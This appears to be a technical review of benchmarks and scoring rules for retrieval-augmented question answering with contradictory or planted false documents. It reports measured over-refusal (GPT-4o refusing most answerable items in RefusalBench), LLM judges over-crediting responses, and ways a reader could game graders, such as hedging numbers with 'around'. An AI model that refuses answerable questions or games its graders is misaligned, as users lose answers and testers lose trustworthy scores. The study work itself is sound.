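1. The conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.
2. The part that both passages leave unassigned is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.
3. The system adds 60% of the conflict to the unassigned part, giving an uncertainty of 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.42.
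4. The two dates share the remaining 0.58 equally.

The system would therefore describe the disagreement. The classical method, Dempster's rule, discards the conflict and rescales what is left. Under that rule, uncertainty would be only 0.11, and the system would pick a date instead.

On CRAG benchmark questions with ambiguous or contradictory evidence, EvidentialRAG had an ECE of 0.122. The three comparison systems scored between 0.154 and 0.245, but the researchers specify how to calculate confidence only for their own system, so that comparison is hard to interpret. A better test changed only the rule for combining passages. With Dempster's rule, ECE was 0.195 and 45.6% of responses had unsupported claims, compared with 34.8% for the full system. Keeping the conflict in the calculation seems to help.

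Some of the published results should be read with caution. The reported F1 for refusals is 71.5, but the reported precision of 72.5 and recall of 68.3 give 70.3. Averaging over three runs can't explain the difference, because the average of several F1 scores is never higher than the F1 of the average precision and recall. Even 70.3 is far above the next best system's 51.5. More puzzling, unsupported claims became rarer as the system abstained less, falling from 38.2% at the lowest thresholds to 32.1% at the highest. Answering more disputed questions directly should have made unsupported claims more common.

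With more than two passages, the formula's result also depends on their order, because later passages replace much of the uncertainty that earlier conflicts created. Suppose each of the five *Prison Break* documents gives 0.8 of its support to its own date. If the three for May 30 come first, the final uncertainty is 0.34 and the system answers "April 4". If the two for April 4 come first, the uncertainty is 0.12 and it answers "May 30". Both values are below 0.35, so the system would present either date as settled. Averaging the conflict between every pair of passages would avoid this problem, but the system calculates that average only as a diagnostic.

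A related system, *ERA* (2026), uses the same theory of evidence to measure conflict between the retrieved documents and the model's memory. It would not necessarily react to two documents that contradict each other.

### Contradictions the score was not tuned on

No confidence score has passed a clean test on a new kind of contradiction. The closest is still the 2022 calibrator that Chen and colleagues trained on AmbigQA, which caught most of the SituatedQA contradictions. But that test set had only 55 questions by the researchers' count, and the calibrator missed more than half of the swapped entities. The results also don't show how often it abstained on the matching sets without a contradiction.

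The newer methods have had easier tests. Hossain and colleagues chose their thresholds on separate questions, but with the same conflict labels as the final evaluation. They did no tuning on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and the system abstained on only 5.2% of them. MuSiQue has no deliberate contradictions, so this result shows that the system rarely abstains without cause, but doesn't test whether it recognizes unfamiliar conflicts.

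Liu, Wang and colleagues trained on artificial contradictions and found that calibration improved on passages from real retrievers. Those passages contained a natural mix of problems, and the researchers did not separate out the contradictions.

In tests by Han and colleagues, a large fall in confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. They trained a version of their risk model without labels for right and wrong answers, to predict when confidence would drop more than 30 points below its level with the correct page alone. When the incorrect page came first, this version detected errors with an AUROC of 0.581, worse than plain confidence at 0.655. The version trained on labeled errors reached 0.725.

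Learned abstention is difficult to transfer to new datasets even without contradictory documents. Terven and colleagues trained a model on TriviaQA questions, without documents, to select which of Qwen3-14B's answers to release. On new TriviaQA questions, it raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On Natural Questions, it scored worse than always abstaining. A calibrator for contradictory documents would have to handle both new questions and new kinds of conflict.

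Comparing the documents directly is the most promising approach, because it doesn't depend on whether the reader noticed the conflict. Answer probability can also work, as it does for Qwen3.5-9B, but an operator has to check it for each model. Stated confidence from a small model without special training should not decide when to abstain. For any of these scores, a convincing test would set the threshold on one kind of contradiction, such as outdated pages, and apply it unchanged to another, such as disputed research findings. It would also need matching questions whose documents agree, since a score that is low for every question would catch every contradiction.

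## Scoring answers that present several sides

The penalty rule and the risk-coverage curve both work only when each response is right, wrong or absent. A response that gives several answers can be partly right, so testers grade it by comparing its answers with a list of valid ones.

### Comparing two lists of answers

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, use the example of a search for Michael Jordan's year of birth. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a false document gives 1998. The valid answers are therefore 1963 and 1956. Four measures are common:

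- *Precision* is the share of the answers in the response that are valid.
- *Recall* is the share of the valid answers that the response includes.
- *F1* combines precision and recall by the same formula as for refusals.
- *Exact match* on the whole set gives a point only if the response includes every valid answer and no wrong one.

| Response | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
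| 1963 and 1956 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Passes |
| 1963 | 100% | 50% | 67% | Fails |
| 1963, 1956 and 1998 | 67% | 100% | 80% | Fails |
| 1998 | 0% | 0% | 0% | Fails |
| "I don't know" | undefined | 0% | 0% | Fails |

Recall, F1 and exact match give an abstention the same score as a wrong answer, which brings back the incentive to guess. F1 also ranks the response that repeats the false year above the one that gives a single true year.

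### From AmbigQA to AmbigDocs

Tests of this kind began with ambiguous questions, which have different answers because they can be read in several ways. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, asked models to find every plausible answer to a question and then rewrite the question once for each answer, so that each version had only one reading. They built 14,042 test and training items from an existing set of questions, more than half of which were ambiguous. *Answering Ambiguous Questions via Iterative Prompting* (2023) reports an average of 2.2 answers.

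ASQA, which followed in 2022, asked for a long-form answer instead of a list. Its main measure, Disambig-F1, uses a second, smaller model. For each reading, that model receives the rewritten question and the response, and extracts a short answer. The score is the word overlap between the extracted answer and the reference, averaged over the readings. The calculation does not check for additional answers, so a wrong one lowers the score only if the smaller model extracts it by mistake.

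In both tests, a poor score could come from the search step as well as from the reader. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) separated the two in *AmbigDocs* by supplying the documents. They used Wikipedia's disambiguation pages to find names shared by several people, places or works, and had language models write questions that each namesake's page answers differently. The dataset has 36,098 questions, with an average of 2.92 answers each. In a manual check of 100 of them, they found wrong answers in 4%.

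Lee and colleagues also noticed that a response can contain every valid answer and still mislead. They asked when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. Llama 2 7B replied that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. Precision and recall are both 100%, but the response describes one man with two terms a century apart. Lee and colleagues therefore sort responses into five categories:

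| Category | Content of the response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every valid answer, each with the right name | Felix Grundy served 1829–1838, Joseph R. Grundy 1929–1930 |
| Partial | Some of the valid answers, each with the right name | Felix Grundy served 1829–1838 |
| Ambiguous | One valid answer, without the full name | Senator Grundy served 1829–1838 |
| Merged | Several valid answers, not kept apart by name | Senator Grundy served 1929–1930 and again 1829–1838 |
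| No answer | An abstention | |

They consider merged answers the most harmful. The ranking of partial, ambiguous and missing answers depends on the question. For example, if nearly everyone who types a name means the same person, an answer about that person is more useful than no answer.

A program assigns the categories by word matching. It counts how many valid answers appear with a distinguishing word from the right name, and how many appear without one. If every valid answer appears with such a word, the program labels the response complete. On 500 responses, the program agreed with a human annotator at a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, close to the 0.85 between two people.

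That agreement holds for the documents in this test, which were all true. The program would be less suitable for documents that contradict each other. It labels a response "no answer" whenever it finds none of the valid answers, so it groups invented answers with abstentions. It also doesn't check for wrong answers, so a complete response still counts as complete if the reader adds a false answer.

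GPT-4 gave complete answers to 58% of the questions when the prompt included two worked examples, about 20 points more than without them. Lee and colleagues also report *entity-answer recall*, which multiplies the recall of each answer by the recall of the entity name it belongs to. GPT-4 scored 0.473 on this measure without examples. All the models scored between 0.70 and 0.80 when they received one document at a time, so most of the difficulty was in telling apart entities with the same name.

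### RAMDocs and the debate method

Wang and colleagues added false documents to this design. Their dataset, RAMDocs, appeared in April 2025 and has 500 questions from AmbigDocs. For each question they drew the following at random:

- one to three valid answers, each with one to three supporting documents
- up to two false documents, made by replacing the right answer in a real page with a plausible wrong one
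- up to two irrelevant or low-quality documents

The average question has 2.20 valid answers and 5.53 documents, of which 3.84 support a valid answer. The main score is exact match on the whole set. A response passes only if it includes every valid answer and no answer supported only by false documents.

Wang and colleagues also built a system for such questions, MADAM-RAG, in which copies of one language model debate:

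1. Each copy receives the question and a single document, and answers from that document alone.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, reads all these answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
3. The copies read the aggregator's text and may revise their answers.
4. The process stops when no answer changes, or after three rounds.

Each document has its own advocate, so two documents that agree can't keep a third from being considered. The table shows the percentage of RAMDocs questions that each system answered with an exact match.

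| Model | No documents | All documents in one prompt | Astute RAG | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.8 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.2 | 20.6 | 20.8 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5 | 25.0 | 13.0 | 28.0 |

Astute RAG, an earlier system, sorts the documents and the model's own memory into internally consistent groups, then answers from the most reliable one. This method suits questions with one right answer better than questions with two.

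The best result without debate is 32.6%. Debate raises it by 1.8 points, or nine questions out of 500, which could be due to chance. The gain for Qwen2.5 is larger and more convincing. Debate also needs about 20 calls to the model instead of one, for three rounds with an average of 5.53 documents. All three models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better with any of these methods.

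Two further experiments tested Llama 3.3, each on 200 questions with two valid answers. In one, a single document supported one of the answers while the number supporting the other rose from one to three. Although all the documents were true, the single prompt's score fell by up to 8%, as the model increasingly left out the answer with less support. Debate reduced this loss. In the other experiment, each valid answer had one document, and the researchers added up to three false ones. The scores for the single prompt and Astute RAG each fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's score also fell but remained higher than theirs.

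### What a reader gains by listing everything

A reader can reach 100% recall by listing every answer it finds, including planted ones, without judging any document. A benchmark that reports only recall gives this policy a perfect score.

F1 also rewards listing every answer, though less. Suppose the documents contain v valid answers and w wrong ones. Listing all of them has an F1 of 2v/(2v + w), while giving a single valid answer has an F1 of 2/(v + 1). In the Michael Jordan example, with two valid answers and one wrong one, these scores are 80% and 67%. They would be equal only if there were two wrong answers. A reader that correctly rejects a false document but misses a valid answer can therefore score lower than a reader that rejects nothing.

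A program that extracted every answer from the documents without error, including the false ones, would get exact-match credit only on questions with no false document. If zero, one and two false documents are equally likely in RAMDocs, that is a third of the questions, slightly more than the best system without debate matches exactly. The program's average F1 would be about 82%, even if every false document gave a different answer. MADAM-RAG with Llama 3.3 had an F1 of 68.6% after one round. The 82% is a reference value, because no real reader extracts answers perfectly. A low score on RAMDocs can come from missed answers as much as from belief in false ones, and reporting scores separately for zero, one and two false documents would help to distinguish these causes.

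Wang and colleagues argue that precision matters more than recall here, because passing on a false answer can do more harm than omitting a true one. The aggregator's precision rose slightly with each round, from 67.4% to 68.6%, while recall tended to fall. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the use. Someone asking about the basketball player hardly needs to hear about the professor, but omitting one side of a medical dispute may matter a great deal.

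A precision measure stops rewarding answers that list every side only if the tester checks each listed answer against the truth. *Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) instead counts an answer as valid if it appears anywhere in the passages. The researchers chose this rule because annotators had drawn the reference answers from single sentences, and the full passages often contained other good answers. The researchers also deliberately added no false passages. On a collection with planted false documents, however, the same measure would give the planted answer full precision.

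### Whether the response admits the contradiction

When documents contradict each other, the response has to give the user both answers and make clear that they can't both be true.

An early test of this was the benchmark that Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024), in *WikiContradict*, built from warnings that Wikipedia editors attach to inconsistent articles. It has 253 questions, each with two contradictory passages. In one example, the passages disagree on whether two or three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse. The grades work as follows:

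- *Correct:* the response gives both answers, shows that they contradict each other and prefers neither.
- *Partially correct:* it gives only one of the answers, or gives both but prefers one.
- *Incorrect:* it gives neither, or combines the two as though both could be true.

A reader that picks one side thus scores higher than one that mentions both and blends them. The ban on preferring an answer makes sense for this test because both passages come from Wikipedia and Hou and colleagues treat them as equally trustworthy. The ban would be a mistake for the *Prison Break* question, where one page explains that May 30 was the date of the finale.

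People graded the responses of five models, all now several generations old, to 48 of the questions. With an ordinary prompt, the best model, Llama 3 70B, was correct on 10.4%, and GPT-4 on 6.3%. When the prompt drew attention to possible contradictions, Llama 3 70B was correct on 43.8% and GPT-4 on only 10.4%. Most of Llama's improvement came from contradictions that were explicit in the text. Its score rose only from 5.9% to 17.6% on those that required some reasoning, such as subtracting the 1,195 deaths on the *Lusitania* from the 1,959 people aboard and comparing the result with another passage's count of survivors.

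Rewarding a reader model for reporting contradictions can also teach it to report ones that don't exist. Hou and colleagues rewrote the pairs of passages so that they agreed, then asked models whether the passages agreed. GPT-4 said yes for 44% of the pairs and reported a contradiction that didn't exist in the rest.

Nachshoni and colleagues score the contradiction separately from the answers. Their dataset, NatConfQA, has 677 questions based on claims about climate and health that fact-checkers had already matched with evidence. In 269 of them, at least two answers conflict. A language model splits each response into separate answers and lists the pairs that the response presents as conflicting. The measures are:

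- *Conflict recall:* the share of the truly conflicting pairs that the response presents as conflicting.
- *Conflict precision:* the share of the pairs it presents as conflicting that really do conflict in the passages.

Scoring should compare pairs of answers because a question can have some answers that are compatible and others that conflict. For example, a response about the effects of aspartame should list the undisputed effects together and present the disputed ones as conflicting. Checking only whether the response mentions a disagreement doesn't show whether it identified the right one.

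Eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a conflict recall between 37.8% and 67.8%, even though the prompt asked for every distinct answer. Adding an instruction to point out conflicts raised recall by 7.5 to 27.6 points. The average rose from 53.1% to 72.9% on questions where all the answers conflicted, but only from 46.0% to 53.3% on questions with both conflicting and compatible answers.

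Nachshoni and colleagues also read 160 responses and found errors in half. The most common error, at 42% of the total, was giving one answer and leaving out the rest. In another 17%, the model blurred the answers together, such as by turning estimates of 0.45 °C and 0.8 °C of warming into "between 0.45 to 0.8". In 13%, it invented an explanation, such as a rise of 0.45 °C until 1945 and 0.8 °C afterwards. Answer recall would give the invented explanation a full score because it includes both figures. Only 5% of the errors were failures to answer.

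### The price of a hedge

Set-based scores suit questions that have several valid answers. If only one answer can be right, listing two is hedging, and the tester has to decide how much credit to give it.

Under *discounted accuracy*, a response with k answers scores 1/k if one of them is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose a reader gives April 4 a 60% chance and May 30 a 40% chance. Listing both dates scores 0.5 for certain, while giving only April 4 scores 0.6 on average, so the reader should give only April 4. In general, listing several answers never scores higher on average than giving the most likely one, because the expected score of a list is the average of its answers' probabilities, which can't exceed the highest of them.

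Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2011), in *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers*, derived this rule from a betting argument. (A credal classifier is a program that may name several categories when it can't choose between them.)

1. A betting house accepts only single answers and pays 1 for a right one.
2. A classifier that has narrowed the options to k can bet on one of them at random, each with equal probability. If the right answer is among them, it wins 1/k on average, whichever one it is.
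3. No other way of choosing guarantees as much, because the right answer might be the one it picks least often.
4. The house can therefore pay 1/k outright for the list.

They then explain why the result is too harsh. One doctor lists every possible disease at each visit, and another names a disease at random. Discounted accuracy gives both the same average score, although only the first is open about not knowing. Someone who dislikes risk prefers a certain half point to an even chance of a whole point, so a pair containing the right answer is worth more than 0.5 to them.

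How much more is a matter of judgment. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) takes a value between 0.65 and 0.8 from their work, and these two limits are the origin of the names u65 and u80. The usual reference is the journal version of the argument, which Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2012) published as *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy*. *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (2019) credits it with a formula that extends the idea to longer lists:

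- Value of a list of k answers that includes the right one = δ/k − γ/k²

Setting δ to 1.6 and γ to 0.6 gives u65, and setting them to 2.2 and 1.2 gives u80. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes both pairs as typical choices.

| Answers listed, one of them right | Discounted accuracy | u65 | u80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.6 |

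Under u65, the reader in the *Prison Break* example should list both dates, because the pair scores 0.65 and the likelier date alone has an expected score of 0.6. When one of two answers must be right, listing both gives a higher expected score whenever the likelier one's probability is below the score for a pair.

Zaffalon and colleagues also show that the advantage of hedging shrinks as the number of predictions grows, because good and bad luck average out. An operator who looks at averages over thousands of questions therefore has less reason to give hedged answers extra credit than a user who asks once and acts on the reply.

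None of these rules penalizes errors, but a tester can combine them with the penalty rule, which subtracts λ for a wrong answer. Let u be the score for listing two answers when one is right. If one of the two must be right, and the likelier one is right with probability p, naming it scores p − λ(1 − p) on average and listing both scores u. Naming one is better only if p exceeds (u + λ)/(1 + λ). At λ = 1, that threshold is 0.75 under discounted accuracy and 0.825 under u65. A reader with p = 0.6 should therefore list both dates when a wrong answer loses a point, even under discounted accuracy.

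If r is the chance that both answers are wrong, listing both earns (1 − r)u − rλ on average, and abstaining is better when r exceeds u/(u + λ). With u65 and λ = 3, that threshold is about 18%. This lets a tester score single answers, pairs and abstentions on the same scale, but the score doesn't depend on whether the response explains which documents support each answer.

The value of u should ideally come from the people who will use the answers. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) proposes two procedures for finding out how users value such lists. Most research on classifiers instead adopts a standard utility from this family, as *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) does.

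### How graders treat hedged text

To apply any of these scores, a grader has to identify the answers in a response and decide whether the response presents each one as correct. Word matching takes little compute and is predictable, but it can't recognize a rejected answer, so it would find a match for 1998 in "One page says 1998, but this is false." It can also miss a valid answer because of a spelling difference, such as "organisation" for "organization", which caused some of the errors in AmbigDocs. An answer box, like the one in Li and colleagues' test, makes the answer easier to find but leaves out the explanation.

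Language models can judge the whole response, but they are less reliable on hedged text than their overall agreement with people suggests. Hou and colleagues used Llama 3 70B as a judge for WikiContradict, and its grades matched human grades on 85.4% of 240 responses. People had graded about 70% of the responses as partially correct, so a judge that gave every response that grade would have matched about 70%. Of the responses Llama graded as correct, 27% were not correct according to the human grades.

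The judge's mistakes favored Mistral 7B, which often gave both answers and then explained the contradiction away. The judge tended to accept this, and graded 39.6% of Mistral's responses as correct, compared with 20.8% for the human graders. On the full set of questions, where no person checked the grades, Mistral 7B came first with 50.6%, ahead of Llama 3 70B with 45.8%. The human graders had marked 43.8% of Llama's responses as correct, more than twice Mistral's share.

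Nachshoni and colleagues used o4-mini as their judge and compared its scores with a person's on 120 responses. The correlations were between 0.62 and 0.67, so the judge's scores accounted for less than half of the variation in the person's. With the ordinary prompt, o3's conflict recall was 46.7% when scored by the person and 67.8% when scored by the judge. The judge's figure covers the full dataset, however, so part of the gap may come from the choice of questions.

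Grading rules can differ even more than graders do. SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Its grading instructions, published in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), allow hedging if the response fully includes the reference answer and contains nothing incorrect or contradictory. *SealQA* (2025) applies the same rule to models that search the web. Other tests have changed it:

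- *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) allows a response to mention several candidates if it finally commits to the right one. If it commits to none, it counts as not attempted.
- *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) marks a response as correct if it "matches, implies or covers" the right answer, and tells the grader to ignore wording that expresses doubt.
- *Cortex* (2026) marks contradictory responses and those that add a false claim as incorrect.

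The table applies each rule as written to two responses about *Prison Break*, with April 4 as the reference answer.

| Grading rule | "Probably April 4, but I'm not certain" | "Two pages give April 4, three give May 30" |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Correct | Not correct, probably incorrect |
| SimpleQA Verified | Correct | Not attempted |
| Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration | Correct | Correct |
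| Cortex | Unclear | Incorrect |

(The *Cortex* entry is unclear because the paper includes uncertain answers under "not attempted", while the instructions to the grader mention only refusals, admissions of not knowing and vague answers.)

With a penalty of λ = 1, the several-sided answer in the last column would score 1, 0 or −1 depending on the rule. Yet it may be the most useful response if the documents contain only the two dates. None of these rules was designed for contradictory documents, and a tester who adopts one also accepts the score it gives such answers.

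Small changes in wording can also affect the grade. If the correct answer is 120,000, "100k" is graded incorrect under the SimpleQA instructions, but "around 100k" is graded not attempted. Under a penalty rule, a reader could avoid losing points by adding "around" to every number it was unsure of.

The names of the measures can also mislead. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) builds on the SimpleQA rules and calls the share of responses graded as not attempted the "hedging rate". But a response such as "probably April 4" counts as an attempt, even though it hedges in the ordinary sense. The benchmark also has a fourth grade, "unknown", for cases where the grader can't tell whether the response agrees with the reference. According to the paper, this improved the grader's accuracy. The same grade would suit answers that present several sides, and a person could then check the answers that receive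 it.

A tester can keep the choice of rule open by having the grader first record which answers the response mentions, which it endorses, and whether it presents the answers as contradictory. A program can then calculate the grade under any of these rules, and anyone who wants to give hedges a different score can recalculate the results without running the reader again.

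## Tests that change the evidence and keep the question

In the QACC dataset, GPT-4o-mini matched the reference answer less often when the search results contradicted each other, but the disputed questions may also have been harder. A *paired design* separates these two causes. The tester asks the same question several times with different evidence, such as sound documents, documents without an answer, a false document, or documents that contradict each other. Because the question and the reader's memory stay the same, any change in the response comes from the evidence or from random variation between runs.

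Suppose a reader abstains on 60 of 100 questions when the documents contradict each other. The tester can repeat the same questions with documents that agree to see whether the reader was responding to the contradiction or would have abstained anyway.

| | Abstains when documents contradict | Answers when documents contradict |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains when documents agree | 38 | 2 |
| Answers when documents agree | 22 | 38 |

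The reader abstains on 40 of the questions even when the documents agree, so the contradictions raised its abstention rate by only 20 points.

### How RefusalBench creates flawed evidence

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) started with questions that leading models could answer from the documents provided. Language models then edited the question or the documents to introduce one of six flaws.

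| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The question asks for the weight of "the bat", and the text mentions a baseball bat and an animal. |
| Contradiction | One sentence gives a company's revenue as $10 million, another as $12 million. |
| Missing information | The question asks who the CEO is, and the text describes only the company's products. |
| False premise | The question asks why the company's Mars division failed, and the company has no such division. |
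| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for the average salary of fifty employees, and the text gives two salaries. |
| Opinion or prediction | The question asks whether a stock is a good investment, and the text gives only its price. |

The 176 editing instructions cover each flaw at three strengths, with about ten instructions for each combination. The reader should still answer at low strength, where the flaw is minor, but refuse at medium and high strength. The same edits can therefore reveal both false and missed refusals.

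Each edit goes through three steps:

1. Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro each carry out an editing instruction on the same question and documents.
2. All four models check every edit. They judge, among other things, whether it has the intended strength and whether a careful reader would refuse for the intended reason.
3. The edit enters the pool only if all four approve.

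Muhamed and colleagues built two test sets in this way. One has 1,600 items based on 100 questions from Natural Questions, each with a single Wikipedia passage. The other has 1,506 items based on 100 questions about science, health, business, law and finance, each with ten passages, up to five of them relevant. A human expert reviewed 180 edits from each set and approved 93.1% of the single-passage edits and 88.3% of the ten-passage edits.

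The four models often disagreed about which edits were good. On the single-passage set, Cohen's kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.19 and never exceeded 0.44. This is partly because kappa tends to be low when nearly every edit passes, but the models also rated their own edits differently than the other models did. Nova Pro approved 98.5% of its own multi-passage edits, while the other models approved 55.5% of them. Claude 4 Sonnet was stricter with its own edits, approving 70.4% of them when the others approved 96.7%.

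Requiring unanimous approval removes many bad edits, but it also removes flaws that any one of the four models failed to recognize, so the remaining flaws may be easier to detect than those in ordinary documents. All four models were also among the readers tested, and Claude 4 Sonnet also graded the single-passage responses.

Muhamed and colleagues argue that testers should generate new edits for every round of testing, because models can learn the items of a fixed benchmark. They calculate how many new items each round needs:

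- Items per round = ln(2R/δ) / (2ε²)

Here R is the number of rounds, ε is the largest acceptable error in the score, and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding that error in at least one round. For ten rounds, an error of 5 points and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the formula gives about 1,200 items. It assumes the items are independent, but hundreds of edits of the same 100 questions are not. The researchers also acknowledge that a developer could still train a model on the editing patterns, even if the edits are new.

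### Results for all six flaws

Each reader was prompted to answer from the documents or give a code for its reason for refusing. *Refusal accuracy* is the share of questions calling for refusal on which the reader gave the right code. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy with one passage (73.0%), but only 36.1% with ten. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest with ten passages (47.4%), down from 62.3% with one.

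These scores count a refusal as correct only if the reader gives the right reason. With one passage, GPT-4o refused 95.7% of the questions it should have refused, but gave the right reason for only 54.1% of its refusals, so its refusal accuracy was about 52%. Readers often defaulted to "missing information", which made up a quarter of all responses. A wrong reason can mislead a user into believing that the documents contain no answer when they contain two. However, the false and missed refusal rates are more relevant to deciding when to abstain.

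| Reader, one passage | False refusal rate | Missed refusal rate | Rise in refusals when the flaw is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 4.3% | 32.9 points |
| Claude models | 32–42% | about 11% | about 47–57 points |
| o4-mini | 17.8% | 21.5% | 60.7 points |

The last column, calculated from the other two, is the difference between a reader's refusal rates on serious and minor flaws. GPT-4o missed the fewest refusals, but it refused most questions whether or not the flaw was serious. The seriousness of the flaw affected o4-mini's decisions almost twice as much as GPT-4o's.

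The false refusal rates here cover only questions with a minor flaw. They don't measure how often GPT-4o would refuse a question with clean documents, which it would probably do much less often.

Across readers, the rates of missed and false refusals had a correlation of −0.78, so readers that missed fewer refusals tended to make more false ones. Muhamed and colleagues conclude that current models can't do well on both. The correlation supports the weaker conclusion that these models differed greatly in caution. The study compared only nine leading models, and a reader with better judgment could reduce both errors, as the gap between o4-mini and GPT-4o suggests.

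In a separate run, the readers also rated their confidence on a five-level scale. They chose the highest level, 90–100%, for 73% to 99% of their responses. At that level, Claude 4 Sonnet was right 68.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 40.6%. Their overall calibration errors were 0.286 and 0.546, the best and worst in the test. Readers had lower calibration errors when they refused (0.226–0.519) than when they answered (0.406–0.580). A refusal with the wrong code counts as an error, so some of this overconfidence is about the reason for refusing rather than the decision to refuse.

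Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason for up to 4,096 tokens improved its refusal accuracy by less than a point. Muhamed and colleagues ran these tests in June and July 2025, so the models are now more than a year old.

### Results for contradictions alone

Contradictions make up about a sixth of the single-passage set, or roughly 270 items, and about 180 of them call for refusal. The three strengths work as follows:

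| Strength | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Official records name Paris as the capital of France, and a blog claims it is Lyon. | Paris |
| Medium | An archive dates a treaty to 1918, a history book to 1919. | Refusal |
| High | A company reports revenue of $2 billion, and a separate filing shows $20 million. | Refusal |

The expert approved 29 of 30 contradictions (96.7%) in the single-passage set and 28 of 30 (93.3%) in the other, so contradictions were among the most reliable edits.

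Contradictions were harder for the readers than some flaws and easier than others. With one passage, refusal accuracy was 76–98% for missing information, but no reader exceeded 31.1% when the documents had the wrong level of detail. GPT-4o scored 98.2% on missing information and less than 52% on contradictions. It rarely answered when it should have refused, so it probably refused most of the other contradictions too but gave the wrong refusal code.

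Even a detailed breakdown of these scores would be weak evidence of how readers weigh competing documents. In the single-passage set, both sides of the contradiction are in the same text. Only the ten-passage set can contain a contradiction between documents, and there the reader also has to ignore irrelevant passages.

The labels also don't allow for answers that present more than one side. A reader that reports both dates for the treaty, with their sources, is marked as failing to refuse because it attempted an answer. Some labels are debatable too. In one medium-strength example, a witness first tells police that a car was blue, then states in a signed affidavit that it was green. The expected response is refusal, but preferring the affidavit is much like preferring official records to a blog, which counts as correct in the low-strength example.

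### One false passage among four without an answer

The experiment by Setiawan in which small models resisted missing evidence but not a false passage comes from a paired benchmark called GRAB-RAG, released in August 2026. It takes 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA, whose questions usually require facts from two articles. Each question comes with five passages in up to four versions:

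- *Supportive:* all five passages are ones that the dataset lists as evidence for the answer. There are usually only one or two of these, so the same passage appears several times.
- *Degraded:* three of the five are supporting passages, and two are related passages without the answer.
- *Missing:* all five are related passages without the answer.
- *Misleading:* one supporting passage now gives a wrong answer, and the other four passages give none.

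The cleanest comparison is between the versions with missing and misleading evidence, because both consist mainly of passages without an answer. Comparing the supportive and misleading versions is less clean because they differ in both the amount of evidence and its truth.

A program created the wrong answers by shifting a number or substituting another name of the same type. It found a usable substitute for only 202 of the Natural Questions items and 330 of the HotpotQA items. In a check of 200 edited passages, 13% no longer made sense. One said the Republic of Indonesia fought Samuel Adams Brewery instead of the Dutch Empire. Excluding the broken edits raised the average answer rate with misleading evidence by 1.2 points, so those edits didn't cause the main result.

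Setiawan compared five ways of getting a reader to abstain. The benchmark's missed refusal rate is how often the reader answers when the evidence is missing or misleading. Its version of the false refusal rate covers only questions that the same model answered correctly from supportive evidence under the plain instruction to abstain. The table gives averages over Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on both question sets.

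| Method | Answers with misleading evidence | False refusals, supportive evidence | False refusals, degraded evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstention | 58.2% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Instruction to abstain if the passages are insufficient | 41.6% | 0% by definition | 8.7% |
| Same instruction, with reasoning first | 37.8% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Abstain if the answer differs from the model's memory | 13.3% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
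| Abstain if a passage contradicts the model's memory | 14.0% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

When the evidence was missing and models were given the plain instruction to abstain, no model answered more than 1% of the questions that appear in both versions. All 30 combinations of model, question set and method had a higher answer rate with the misleading passage than with missing evidence.

The last two methods first prompt the model for an answer without any passages. If it gives one with a stated confidence of at least 50%, the system compares that answer with the passages or with the answer drawn from them. This blocks many false answers, but it also blocks many true ones because small models often recall facts incorrectly.

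To confirm the cause, Setiawan reran the last method for Llama on Natural Questions, replacing the model's memory with the correct answer. False refusals on supportive evidence fell from 30.5% to 1.1%. On degraded evidence they fell only from 63.9% to 58.3%, perhaps because the program that compares passages with answers treats some unrelated passages as contradictions.

### Whether a correct answer should count as a failure

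When the passage is misleading, GRAB-RAG counts every answer as a failure, even a correct one. Setiawan explains that the benchmark tests whether the reader notices unreliable evidence, and that a correct answer could be luck. This choice hardly affects the results. Under the plain instruction to abstain, about 3% of the answers were correct, and not counting them as failures would lower the average failure rate from 41.6% to about 40.3%.

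A stronger objection is that abstention may not be the right response. Under the prompt, the reader must use only the passages and abstain if they lack enough information. One passage appears to answer the question and none of the others contradicts it, so a reader that follows these instructions will give the wrong answer. To pass, it has to reject the passage based on its own memory, which the prompt doesn't allow. The models also had little memory to rely on, since they answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly without passages.

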